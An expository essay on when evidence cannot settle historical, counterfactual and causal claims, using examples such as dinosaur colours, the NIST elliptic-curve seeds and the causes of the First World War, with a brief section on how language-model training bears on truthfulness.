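# Historical, counterfactual and interpretive claims that the evidence cannot settle, and what truthfulness about them requires of AI

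## What does it mean to say that the evidence underdetermines a claim?

Evidence underdetermines a claim when it fits both that claim and at least one rival that contradicts it, and does not favour either enough to decide between them. This is common in daily life and in the sciences. It is hardest to resolve in questions about what caused a past event, what would have happened if something had gone differently, and what an author meant by a text, because the event is over, the alternative never took place, and the author is often dead. Scholars have argued over such questions for centuries. People now also put them to AI language models, which answer whether or not anyone could ever check the answer.

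The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the idea with a shopping trip. Someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, which would have cost $12. But they could have bought one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two, and the total doesn't show which. One more fact could settle it. If the bag held seven pieces of fruit, for example, the shopper bought three oranges and four apples. But if the household has eaten the fruit, lost the receipt and forgotten the purchase, there may never be such a fact to find, even though the bag held a definite number of oranges.

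*Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on ethics, gives the example of a man who comes home to an open balcony door. He may have forgotten to close it, the wind may have forced it open, or his wife may have come home early and opened it. Each explanation would lead him to expect an open door, so he cannot tell from the open door which one is true. The chapter also requires that the explanations conflict, which is harder to check. A forecast in Celsius and the same forecast in Fahrenheit do not conflict, and historical explanations often don't either. "Bad harvests caused the revolt" and "a new tax caused the revolt" can both be true if the tax fell on people who were already hungry.

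### The general thesis and the local kind

In philosophy, "underdetermination" usually refers to a much broader idea, which goes back to the French physicist and historian of science Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Duhem observed that scientists always test a hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments, background conditions and other theories. When a prediction fails, any of these may be at fault. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried the same approach with Mercury, postulating a planet named Vulcan, but no such planet existed, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He described beliefs as a web that touches experience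 only at its edges, and argued that a person can hold on to any single belief by changing enough of the others.

Many writers in science studies concluded from arguments like these that evidence can never fully determine the content of a theory, so social or political interests must determine the rest. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, points out that this conclusion requires every theory to have rivals that all possible evidence would confirm equally well, a claim he considers little more than speculation. Most accounts of inductive reasoning allow two theories with the same observable consequences to receive different support, for instance because one of them follows from a wider theory that other evidence supports. Norton is also suspicious of the standard examples, such as versions of Newton's mechanics that differ only over which state of motion counts as absolute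 rest. If a proof that two theories have the same observable consequences is short enough for a journal article, they may be the same theory in different words.

Defenders of Quine reply that the principles of good reasoning that Norton and others rely on are themselves beliefs in the web, and so open to revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved, but we don't need to resolve it to discuss disputed claims about the past. Those claims involve a more modest, local kind of underdetermination, in which the obtainable evidence fits two specific hypotheses. (Norton uses "local" differently, for Duhem's route to the general thesis.) Norton accepts that particular cases like this occur. The local kind also avoids the complaint of the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who wanted critics to produce an actual rival before asking anyone to doubt a theory, because historians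 usually already have a rival hypothesis that a colleague defends.

The local kind also arises differently from the physics examples. No observer could detect Newton's absolute rest, but if a town burned down in the third century, a bystander with a good view could have told arson from accident. Although the two hypotheses predicted different observations at the time, they may not predict different traces, meaning whatever the event left behind that survives today, such as a document, a bone or a chemical residue. The question is only unsettled so far if an unexamined trace could still separate the hypotheses, and the underdetermination is permanent if no future observation will separate them.

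Whether the evidence underdetermines a claim depends largely on how detailed the claim is. A layer of charcoal may establish beyond reasonable doubt that a town burned, but not whose lamp started the fire. Malaterre (2024), in *Overdetermination, underdetermination, and epistemic granularity in the historical sciences*, argues that shifts in this level of detail can explain why researchers regard a claim about the past as over-supported at one moment and underdetermined at another. So "we can't know what happened to the town" is usually too strong, because the evidence nearly always settles some less detailed description.

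### Putting numbers on it

Probability theory makes the idea more exact. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. A form of Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, says how evidence should change those odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

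In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes this ratio as the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the data better than its negation does. The evidence affects the posterior odds only through this ratio.

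Suppose two scholars disagree about whether the burned town was destroyed by arson or by accident, and assume for simplicity that these are the only possibilities. One scholar gives arson a probability of 80%, and the other gives it 30%. Excavators then uncover a thick layer of ash. Ash is equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying each scholar's odds by 1 leaves their probabilities at 80% and 30%, and finding more ash in other trenches would not change them either.

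Next the excavators find jars of pitch stacked against the inside of the town gate, and both scholars agree that such a find is four times as likely under arson as under accident. The first scholar's odds of arson go from 4 to 1 up to 16 to 1, which is about 94%. The second scholar's go from 3 to 7 up to 12 to 7, which is about 63%. Both have responded correctly to the same find, but only the first is now nearly sure of arson.

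Their odds differ by a factor of about nine both before and after the discovery. Evidence whose weight they agree on can never shrink that factor, but enough of it can move both their probabilities so close to 0, or to 1, that the difference stops mattering. Three independent finds as strong as the pitch would put them at about 99.6% and 96%, and most people would call the question settled. The finds must be independent, because a second chronicler who copied the first adds almost no evidence. *Historiographic Reasoning* (Tucker, 2025) bases its account of historical knowledge on multiple independent pieces of evidence of this sort, and uses the same probabilistic relations to explain why history writing is underdetermined. In these terms, evidence underdetermines a claim when its combined likelihood ratio is 1, or too close to 1 to bring people with different but reasonable starting points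 to the same verdict.

The example is simpler than real life, most obviously because the two scholars agree on how to interpret the pitch. Suppose the second scholar thinks that merchants routinely stored pitch by the gate and that an arsonist would have used it up, so that the jars are four times as likely to be found if the fire was an accident. The second scholar then drops from 30% to about 10% while the first rises to 94%, so the same evidence has widened their disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that the problem is general. Two ideally rational people may still disagree after seeing a finite amount of the same evidence, and their opinions may move further apart even if the evidence never runs out.

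Two explanations can both fit the ruins without being equally probable, because the prior odds may favour one of them. Those odds need not be a matter of taste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, they can reflect how often something happens in comparable cases, or whether a hypothesis comes with a credible causal mechanism. Someone who knows that most fires in towns of that period began by accident has a reason to lean towards accident even if nothing in the ruins favours it.

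The assumption that arson and accident are the only possibilities may also be wrong. Perhaps the town council burned an infected quarter to stop a plague. The same encyclopedia entry warns that we usually cannot calculate how probable the evidence would be under "something we haven't thought of". A posterior of 94% therefore assumes that one of the listed explanations is true.

### Four conditions that look alike

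An expert who says "nobody knows" may be describing any of four different situations.

| Condition | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found the evidence yet | What do the unread Herculaneum scrolls contain? | Reading them |
| The evidence no longer exists | What exactly did Byron write in the memoirs that his friends and publisher burned in 1824? | An unknown copy, if there is one |
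| The question is too vague to have one answer | When did the Roman Empire fall? | Deciding what counts as its fall |
| There is no fact of the matter | Did Hamlet have an even number of hairs on his head? | Nothing |

The Herculaneum scrolls show how easily people can mistake unread evidence for lost evidence. The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD carbonised a library at Herculaneum, and hundreds of its scrolls stayed sealed because no one could open them safely (Vesuvius Challenge, *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time*, 2026). On 25 June 2026 the Vesuvius Challenge, a project that promotes technology for reading the scrolls, announced that it had read one from beginning to end without unrolling it. Balmer (2026), in *Complete text of carbonised Herculaneum scroll unlocked for first time*, reports that the researchers used AI and advanced imaging, and that the project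 would put its data, code and models online to speed up work on the rest. It is harder to say whether evidence that has perished can ever return in some other form.

Byron's memoirs contained particular words, so any claim about their wording is true or false even if nobody can find out which. The question of when the Roman Empire ended is different. Two possible dates are 476, when the last emperor in Italy lost his throne, and 1453, when the Ottomans took Constantinople. Historians know a good deal about both events, and more documents would not help anyone choose between the dates. The person asking has to say which empire they mean and what would count as its end.

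There is no fact about how many hairs Hamlet has, because Shakespeare's text doesn't fix the number and there is no actual man whose hairs could be counted. Norton has a similar suspicion about Newton's absolute rest, that two theories may appear to disagree about the world when nothing in the world corresponds to the difference between them. Some counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened if something had been different, may also lack a fact that would settle them. If nobody tossed a coin, it is not obvious what would make it true that it would have come up heads. Philosophers disagree about that, so it can be unclear which of the four conditions a question is in. A question like "Why did the First World War begin?" probably involves missing papers, burned papers and an ambiguous "why" all at once.

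### How language models learn, and what it means for them to be truthful

A language model is a program that generates text a word or part of a word at a time. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, by adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. At this stage it is trained to predict what people wrote, which is not always what happened. If nine books call the town's fire arson because all nine copied one chronicle, they count as roughly one piece of evidence under Bayes' rule. Next-word training has no such rule built in, so nine repetitions can influence the model much more than one.

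Developers then train the model with rewards. A scoring procedure gives each of the model's answers a number, and further adjustments make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In arithmetic the score comes from an answer key, the set of answers that the scorer treats as correct; in programming it can come from tests. Where there is no key, developers can use ratings from people, or from another model that imitates those people or applies written criteria, but then the reward depends on the raters' judgement. Nobody has a key for the burned town that anyone could verify. If a developer enters "arson" as the correct answer, training will reward the model for asserting arson, even if the fire was an accident.

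Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out to be true. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, so we cannot tell from one fire whose cause is never found whether the scholar at 94% or the scholar at 63% was better calibrated. Someone can also be perfectly calibrated without knowing the subject. If half the statements on a true-or-false quiz are true, a person who gives each one a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated, but her answers don't help anyone tell which ones are true.

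Truthfulness means saying what is true, whatever the speaker believes, while honesty means saying only what one believes. A museum guide who sincerely repeats a wrong date is honest but not truthful. A dealer who invents a history for a vase and happens to get it right has said something true, but dishonestly. Honesty is harder to assess in a language model, because researchers have to infer what the model believes from its behaviour or internal workings. To assess truthfulness, they only need to compare the statement with the world. In the case of the town, nobody can check "it was arson" this way, but anyone who has studied the excavation can check "the surviving traces fit both arson and accident".

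## Which questions about the past can never be settled?

Whether anyone can ever settle a question about the past depends on how many traces the event left and how well they last. Philosophers of science have argued over both points since the early 2000s. They mostly discuss dinosaurs, asteroids and fossils, but their arguments apply equally to a burned town or a lost manuscript.

### Why events are hard to erase

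The optimists start from an observation by the philosopher David Lewis, who also used it to explain counterfactuals. When a baseball breaks a window, pieces of glass land on both sides of the frame. Anyone who finds a few pieces can infer that the window broke, and someone else could infer it from a different few. An event usually leaves many separate sets of traces, each of them enough, given the laws of nature, to show that the event happened. Causes seldom determine their effects in this way. A short circuit, for example, can start a house fire only if something flammable is nearby and no sprinkler puts the fire out. Lewis called this difference between traces and causes the asymmetry of overdetermination.

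Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, illustrates the asymmetry with the difficulty of committing a perfect crime. To prevent a shooting, the criminal only has to not fire the gun. Hiding it afterwards requires removing footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust one by one, because wiping away one footprint leaves the others in place. Faking an event is hard for the same reason, since other traces will usually reveal the fake.

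Cleland was answering Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, who had called hypotheses about the distant past unscientific because no experiment can test them. She argued that researchers don't need to repeat the event, because they can list rival explanations and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that singles out one of the rivals as the best explanation of everything found so far. Since most events leave many traces, researchers have many chances of finding a smoking gun.

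Cleland's main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Before 1980, the proposed causes included disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid. Luis and Walter Alvarez then found about ten parts per billion of the metal iridium in the thin layer of rock that marks the end of the Cretaceous period, compared with a normal level of about 0.3. Only volcanoes or an asteroid could plausibly have been the source. Geologists then found large deposits of shocked quartz in the same layer, of a kind they knew only from impact craters and the sites of nuclear explosions, and most of them accepted that there had been an impact. They later found a crater of the right age in Mexico, but they had already agreed that failing to find one would be only weak evidence against an impact, because geological activity could have destroyed it. The layer also contains glass droplets, soot and gases from outside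 the Earth, so Cleland argues that the case for an impact would have been excellent even without the iridium.

She acknowledges limits to her optimism. A smoking gun favours one hypothesis over the others being considered, and a better hypothesis may turn up later. A few events may leave no trace, and traces fade and can disappear. She also allows that a set of traces may make an event only very probable, whereas Lewis thought it would be conclusive.

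### Traces that nobody can read, and traces that are gone

Turner (2005), in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science*, argues that Cleland's conclusion doesn't follow even if Lewis was right. Lewis's claim is about which traces exist, and a trace that nobody can read is no help to a historian. Light from the burning town is still travelling through space and might in principle show who dropped the lamp, but nobody will ever catch it. Cleland counts escaping light among a criminal's traces, and she grants that some traces are too small, scattered or complicated for any human to decode.

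Other traces disappear. Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A ball released at the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and nobody can tell from its final position where on the rim it started. Sober and Mike Steel later showed that information about the past decays exponentially when, roughly, each state depends only on the one just before it and the process can lead from any state to any other.

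A chain of scribes shows how fast that can be. Suppose a chronicle records whether the town's fire began by day or by night, and each scribe who copies the previous copy has a probability e of switching the answer. After n copies,

P(the copy is right) = ½ × [1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ]

With an error rate of 10%, the first copy is right 90% of the time. If it has "night", that multiplies the odds of a night-time fire by 9. The tenth copy is right about 55% of the time and multiplies the odds by only about 1.24. By the twentieth copy the factor is 1.02, and the manuscript provides almost no evidence on this point, although it may be legible. Several independent chains of copies would help, but their combined weight also shrinks towards zero if every chain keeps getting longer.

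Many real processes don't meet the conditions. Mud that buries a feather and hardens into rock can preserve some of the feather's structure for over a hundred million years. So how much information survives is an empirical question, and Turner thinks philosophers should stop trying to answer it by reasoning alone, as he says he once tried to.

Finally, he argues against Cleland that we sometimes know enough about these processes to predict that the deciding evidence is gone. His definition of local underdetermination includes this prediction. It requires that the available evidence favors neither hypothesis, that neither has a clear advantage in simplicity or explanatory power, and that background theories give some reason to think no future evidence will break the tie. A researcher can have good grounds for predicting this and still be wrong.

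In 2015, Turner wrote that optimists and pessimists differ in emphasis. Much of that difference depends on the level of detail, which Malaterre stresses. In the extinction debate, for example, Patrick Forber and Eric Griffith, whom Turner quotes, had little doubt in 2011 that an impact played some part. But they could not yet determine from the data whether the impact alone was largely responsible or whether other events, such as huge volcanic eruptions in India, were also needed.

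### How past events constrain one another

Cleland and Turner both focus on the link between a past event and what survives of it today. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, grants that much of geology works as Cleland describes, but says that some important research involves no search for a smoking gun. Scientists can instead use the links between past events themselves. Currie, in *Hot-Blooded Gluttons*, argues that these links explain how scientists build detailed, well-supported accounts from very sparse remains.

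His title refers to the sauropods, the long-necked plant-eating dinosaurs. Were they warm-blooded? Their bones show that the largest grew from about 5 kilograms to around 50 tonnes in some 20 years, which seems impossible for a cold-blooded animal. But warm-blooded animals need far more food. A 5-tonne African elephant spends 16 hours a day eating, and by one estimate the larger sauropods needed 237 kilograms of plants a day.

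Martin Sander and Marcus Clauss's proposed solution is that sauropods didn't chew, so they could swallow food quickly and digest it in an enormous gut. Not chewing also meant they didn't need the heavy teeth and large heads of mammals, and a small head made a very long neck possible. With a long neck, a sauropod could reach a lot of food without moving the rest of its body. Currie points out that this account of feeding and the claim that sauropods were warm-blooded support each other. If they were warm-blooded, they must have eaten in some way like this, and if they could eat this efficiently, it is more believable that such large animals were warm-blooded.

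This is not circular, because each claim has evidence besides the other. The bones show growth rates, while fossil dung, trackways and experiments on the living relatives of Jurassic plants provide evidence about feeding. Currie notes that Cleland regards coherent stories about the past as too speculative to count for much, and Cleland's worry is fair when the parts of a story are only loosely connected. Physiology relates body heat to food fairly strictly, but no comparable relationship connects a bad harvest to a particular person's decision to burn down a town.

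Even so, historians can use the same method. If tax records showed that the inhabitants had left the town months before the fire, an accident with a cooking pot would become less likely, even though the records are not a trace of the fire. In the odds calculation, knowledge of one event can change the prior odds of a claim about another.

### The seeds of the NIST elliptic curves

In October 2026 researchers answered a question about the 1990s that the man at the centre of it had been unable to answer. The question concerned elliptic curve cryptography, which protects much of the web. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of standard curves in 2000, each with a 160-bit number called a "seed". Users put the seed through a hash function to get one of the numbers that define the curve. A hash function scrambles any input into a number of fixed length and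 is impractical to reverse.

The hash prevented anyone from choosing the curve directly, but someone could still try one seed after another until a secretly weak curve came up. People therefore wanted to know where the seeds came from. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied them without explanation.

The best available answer was the memory of Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee said to have generated the seeds in 1997. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda quotes someone who had spoken to Solinas. Solinas had said that he hashed a sentence along the lines of "Jerry deserves a raise." His computer was later replaced or upgraded, and the exact sentence was lost. When people began to ask, he tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none matched. In another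 version, which Anthropic quotes, the sentence also mentioned his colleague Bob Reiter, who wrote the code but didn't remember the details either.

Solinas died in early 2023. That October, Valsorda and other contributors offered $12,288 for the answer, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. The announcement encouraged password crackers to try English sentences about Jerry with a counter attached, but warned that some details in these second-hand recollections might be wrong.

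The passphrase theory, that someone had made the NIST elliptic curve seeds by hashing a sentence, was wrong. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's AI model, Claude, without mentioning that theory. The model found the origin in under half an hour. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which the NSA's program had started from the computer's clock.

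A generator of this kind only looks random, because starting it from the same number always produces the same sequence. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the procedure. The program started the generator from the time, counted in seconds, and collected the output in blocks of 20 bytes. It tested each block as a possible seed and rejected those that didn't produce a valid curve.

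Valsorda then wrote his own version of the procedure in another programming language. When he ran it starting from 871,696,354, the clock reading for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate was the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. Four other starting times, between May 1997 and April 1998, give the seeds of the other four curves covered by the bounty.

The match is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence, and few claims about the past have support this strong. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, so trying the first 10,000 candidates for each second would test about 6 × 10¹¹ numbers. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so the chance of hitting one particular seed by luck is less than 1 in 10³⁶. The procedure produced all five seeds.

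The check was easy because the seeds themselves were traces of how the NSA had made them. They had been public since 2000, every digit was exact, and a short program connected them to a clock reading that a computer could find by trial and error. Historians rarely have anything like this. For example, no program can calculate the exact pattern of ash that arson would leave in a ruined town.

It was also partly luck that anyone could find the answer. If the seeds really had been hashes of a sentence, they would still have been traces of it, but a long or odd enough sentence might have been impossible to guess. If the NSA had used a physical source of noise, such as dice, there would have been nothing to reconstruct. The evidence available to the public in 2023 fitted all of these possibilities, so people would have had to know the answer already to tell whether the question could ever be settled.

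Some of the history is still missing. Even with all the rules Valsorda could work out, the procedure yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as the authorities published, and he doesn't know why they skipped the others. Perhaps the program also used the generator for its validity tests, which used up some candidates, or perhaps a bug made it reject good seeds about half the time. Owen (2026) adds in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that Anthropic didn't explain one seed from a less-used family of curves or the origin of most of the curves' base points, which are also published constants. The clock reading also doesn't explain how the story about the joke sentence began.

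The skipped candidates are weaker evidence of a backdoor than they may seem. An attack that two cryptographers described in 2017 would have required a choice of roughly 10²¹ seeds (about 70 bits). Valsorda calculates that if the NSA could pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had about a billion options (barely 30 bits). That rules out the attack, whatever the reason for the gaps.

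### A count that nobody will make, and a colour that somebody did see

In contrast to the seeds, Turner uses the exact number of tyrannosaurs alive just before the asteroid hit as an example of a safe "never". Only a tiny fraction of the members of any species become fossils. The other tyrannosaur carcasses rotted or were eaten, so better ways of studying the surviving bones will not give an exact count of the animals that left none. Palaeontologists might estimate the population within some range, but they could not determine the exact number. Turner also gives the example of whether it rained on a particular spot 3,000 years ago.

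Several people read Byron's memoirs before they were burned and could describe their contents. But the story of the seeds shows how badly a sincere recollection can fail, and no surviving text would let anyone reconstruct the exact words.

The unread scrolls from Herculaneum looked nearly as hopeless until people found a way to read one without unrolling it. The colour of dinosaurs is a more instructive case, because the philosopher Turner had publicly predicted that the question would stay open. In 2005 Turner offered it as an example of local underdetermination, since pigments decay and artists could paint the same skeleton grey or striped without contradicting any fossil.

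Around the same time, Jakob Vinther, a graduate student, was looking at fossil feathers through an electron microscope. In Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs*, he recalls seeing millions of sausage-shaped structures. His supervisor, Derek Briggs, told him that he and others had been finding those structures for decades and had identified them as bacteria. Vinther thought they were melanosomes, the tiny bodies that contain pigment in feathers and skin. According to The Scientist, nearly everyone he told thought at first that the idea was a whim.

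A striped fossil feather from Brazil helped decide between the two. Researchers at the University of Bristol report that its dark bands contain the structures, lined up as they are in a living blackbird's feather, while the light bands show only bare rock. Bacteria feeding on a dead feather should have left remains in both kinds of band. Melanosomes also differ in shape according to their pigment, so researchers can infer a fossil animal's colour by comparing its melanosomes with those of living birds. In 2010 one team concluded that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Another described *Anchiornis* as mostly grey and dark, with a reddish crown and black-tipped white feathers on its limbs.

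These inferences have critics. NC State's *True Colors* (2015) questions whether anyone can be sure a given structure is a melanosome, since microbes also cover a decaying feather and some make the same pigment. Turner mentions experiments in which heat and pressure shrank melanosomes, and two studies with conflicting conclusions about whether *Archaeopteryx* had black wing feathers or light ones with dark edges. Scientists also still have no good way to find out the colour of a dinosaur's eyes.

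*Stepping forwards by looking back* (Currie 2021) presents the debate about historical science as mainly about missing data. But in the cases of the seeds and the feathers, people already had the deciding data and misunderstood it. The numbers for the seeds had been public for 26 years, and palaeontologists had been looking at the feather structures for decades.

### Judging whether a question is closed

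Anyone who claims that a question can never be settled should be able to name the trace that would have settled it and say what happened to that trace. "The animals left no remains" is a reason of this kind. "Nobody can think of a way to find out" is much weaker, because it is as much about the researchers as about the evidence, and it would have applied to the colour of fossil feathers in 2004. The claim is stronger if someone has directly studied how such traces are destroyed, as palaeontologists do when they put feathers under heat and pressure to see what survives.

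Researchers should ask whether anything the event produced survives exactly, even if it looks meaningless. A random-looking number, a list of prices or a pattern of errors shared by several manuscripts may let someone test a guess with little effort, so a question that has been open for decades can be settled in an afternoon. Researchers should also check whether better-documented events limit what could have happened, as the need for food limits theories about sauropods.

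Questions about details, such as an exact number, a private motive or the weather on one day, are also more likely to stay unsettled than general questions about the same event. Predicting that a question will never be settled is safer when few people are trying to settle it. Turner thinks the steady demand for colour pictures of dinosaurs may have made his own prediction riskier.

Turner's most useful suggestion is to say which methods a prediction covers. "We will probably never know the colours of the dinosaurs using the methods we have" was a reasonable claim in 2005, and it has held up, because nobody has worked out the colours with the methods of that time. Turner calls this a current-methods bet. He calls the much bolder claim that "No future method will reveal them", which turned out to be false, a methods-neutral bet. He would still allow methods-neutral bets, because the one about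 the tyrannosaur count seems safe and because scientists rely on such bets when they decide which problems to leave alone.

The evidence on how often such judgements have been right is mostly anecdotal. Failures are easier to collect, because a new discovery can refute such a judgement at once, while a correct one is never finally confirmed and rarely makes the news. In 1790 Immanuel Kant declared it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain a blade of grass by natural laws, and on the usual reading Darwin proved him wrong. Turner's prediction was refuted after about three years, so even a weaker forecast that nobody would find out soon would have failed.

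Magnus (2005), in *Background Theories and Total Science*, discusses an argument that would make it unsafe to judge that any question can never be settled. A new background theory might always make old evidence relevant, so no choice between theories could be underdetermined for all time. Melanosomes are a good example of this possibility, but the possibility alone is no reason to expect an exact count of the last tyrannosaurs. Turner also warns against becoming optimistic in general because of one success, partly because each answer tends to raise more detailed questions. Now that scientists can say something about the feathers of an adult *Sinosauropteryx*, they can ask what colour its hatchlings were, which they may or may not ever find out.

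## Can we know what caused an event, or what would have happened without it?

Historians can follow the outbreak of the First World War almost hour by hour, but they still disagree about what caused it. On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible, secured Germany's support and declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia mobilised to defend Serbia, Germany declared war on Russia and its ally France, and Britain entered the war on 4 August, after German troops had invaded Belgium. In the early 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer held Germany wholly responsible. In 2012 the Australian historian Christopher Clark argued that no single country was to blame, because they had all stumbled into the war.

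### Why historians disagree about 1914

Some of the disagreement comes from missing evidence. British bombers destroyed most of the German army's archive in Potsdam in April 1945, including many papers on its war plans. Nobody has found full minutes of the talks that the French president, Raymond Poincaré, held with Russian leaders in St Petersburg in July 1914. Such minutes might show how firmly France had promised to back Russia.

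Historians would still disagree even if they had every document, because they are often answering different questions. The assassination explains well why war broke out in August 1914 and not the following spring, but it explains much less well why the great powers fought at all. The alliances, the arms race and Germany's fear of Russia's growing strength explain that better, but they had existed for years, so they can't explain the month. "No war" is also ambiguous. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015), the political scientist Jack Levy asks whether it means no local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, and whether it means none that summer or none for several years. Two historians can name different causes without contradicting each other if they have different wars or different dates in mind.

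Historians who agree on the question may still pick different causes from the many conditions that had to be in place. *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005) collects claims that something was a necessary condition of the First World War, meaning that the war would not have happened without it. Samuel Williamson suggests that leaders might have averted the crisis by leaving out any one of a series of decisions they made in July. Stephen Van Evera names the belief, common among European leaders, that attacking was easier than defending. Richard Ned Lebow names the assassination. All three could be right, because the war could have needed all of these conditions, just as a fire needs a spark, fuel and oxygen.

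A fire needs oxygen, but people don't usually call oxygen the cause of a fire that burned down a town. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people usually reserve the word "cause" for something abnormal or for a deliberate human act, and treat everything else as background. Others pick whatever they could have changed, or the last thing to happen. A historian of 1914 who is looking for wrongdoing will concentrate on decisions in Vienna and Berlin. One who wants to know why that crisis led to war when earlier ones ended peacefully may concentrate on the assassination, and someone designing a peace settlement may care most about the alliances. *The Outbreak of World War I as a Case Study*, a university teaching handout, sorts the causes into permissive conditions, facilitating factors and triggers instead of singling one out.

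Levy warns against assuming that the last step mattered most. A player may drop the pass that would have won the game, but many earlier plays also contributed to the score. No archival evidence could settle which rule for picking causes is correct, because the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. Historians can at least say which rule they are using.

### Why causal claims depend on counterfactuals

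A causal claim about one event is different from a causal claim about a kind of event. *Singular and generic causal assertions* (2009) contrasts asking why the Nicaraguan Revolution occurred with asking why twentieth-century revolutionary movements succeeded in some circumstances and failed in others. Researchers can study the general question by comparing many revolutions, but to show that a particular decision made the difference in Nicaragua, they also have to consider what would have happened there without it.

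The philosopher David Hume treated these two ideas as the same in the eighteenth century. In a passage that Goertz and Levy quote, he defined a cause as something that is always followed by the same kind of effect, "or, in other words", something without which the effect would never have existed. David Lewis replied that the second definition is completely different from the first. The first is hard to apply to 1914, since there has been only one First World War. Lewis developed the second, counterfactual definition, and many historians and political scientists reason in a similar way. Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that counterfactuals are central to how political scientists assess causes, and his examples include research on the war's origins.

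An event can cause an outcome that would have happened without it, so the simplest counterfactual test doesn't always work. Suppose two arsonists set fire to opposite ends of a town on the same night, and either fire alone would have destroyed all of it. The town would still have burned if only one of them had acted, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither caused its destruction. Similarly, even if Germany would have found another pretext for war had the assassination failed, the assassination could still have caused the war that took place.

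A doctor can see what happens to a patient who takes a pill, but not what would have happened to the same patient at the same moment without it. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. Researchers can still learn what the pill does in general by giving it to some people in a group at random and comparing the average results of those who did and didn't get it. Holland distinguished this question about the effects of a cause from Lewis's question about the cause of an effect, and Goertz and Levy quote him as seeing an "unbridgeable gulf" between the two approaches.

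### What a perfect experiment can't tell us

Suppose researchers choose 1,000 of 2,000 plants at random and spray them with a chemical. Within a month, 80% of the sprayed plants die, compared with 40% of the unsprayed ones. The chemical is clearly dangerous. But how likely is it that a given dead plant from the sprayed group would have lived without the spray?

The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl call this the probability of necessity: the chance that an event which followed a cause would not have happened without that cause. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), worked out how closely experiments can determine it. To see the reasoning, sort the plants by what would happen to each of them with and without the spray:

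- "Caused" plants die only if someone sprays them.
- "Doomed" plants die either way.
- "Prevented" plants die only if nobody sprays them, perhaps because the chemical kills a beetle that would have killed the plant.
- "Immune" plants survive either way.

Nobody can tell by looking at a dead sprayed plant whether it was the caused or the doomed type. But because the researchers assigned the spray at random, the four types should be equally common in both groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups get larger. The sprayed plants that die are the caused and the doomed, so those two types make up 80% of all the plants. The unsprayed plants that die are the doomed and the prevented, which make up 40%. The doomed are in both totals, so the share of caused plants must be 40 percentage points higher than the share of prevented ones.

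The experiment doesn't show how many prevented plants there are. If there are none, then 40% of the plants are caused, 40% are doomed and 20% are immune. Every prevented plant we add requires one more caused plant, one fewer doomed plant and one fewer immune plant. We run out of immune plants when the prevented ones reach 20%. These are the two extremes:

| Type | No prevented plants | As many prevented plants as possible |
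|---|---:|---:|
| Caused | 40% | 60% |
| Doomed | 40% | 20% |
| Prevented | 0% | 20% |
| Immune | 20% | 0% |
| Sprayed plants that die | 80% | 80% |
| Unsprayed plants that die | 40% | 40% |
| Probability of necessity | 40/80 = 50% | 60/80 = 75% |

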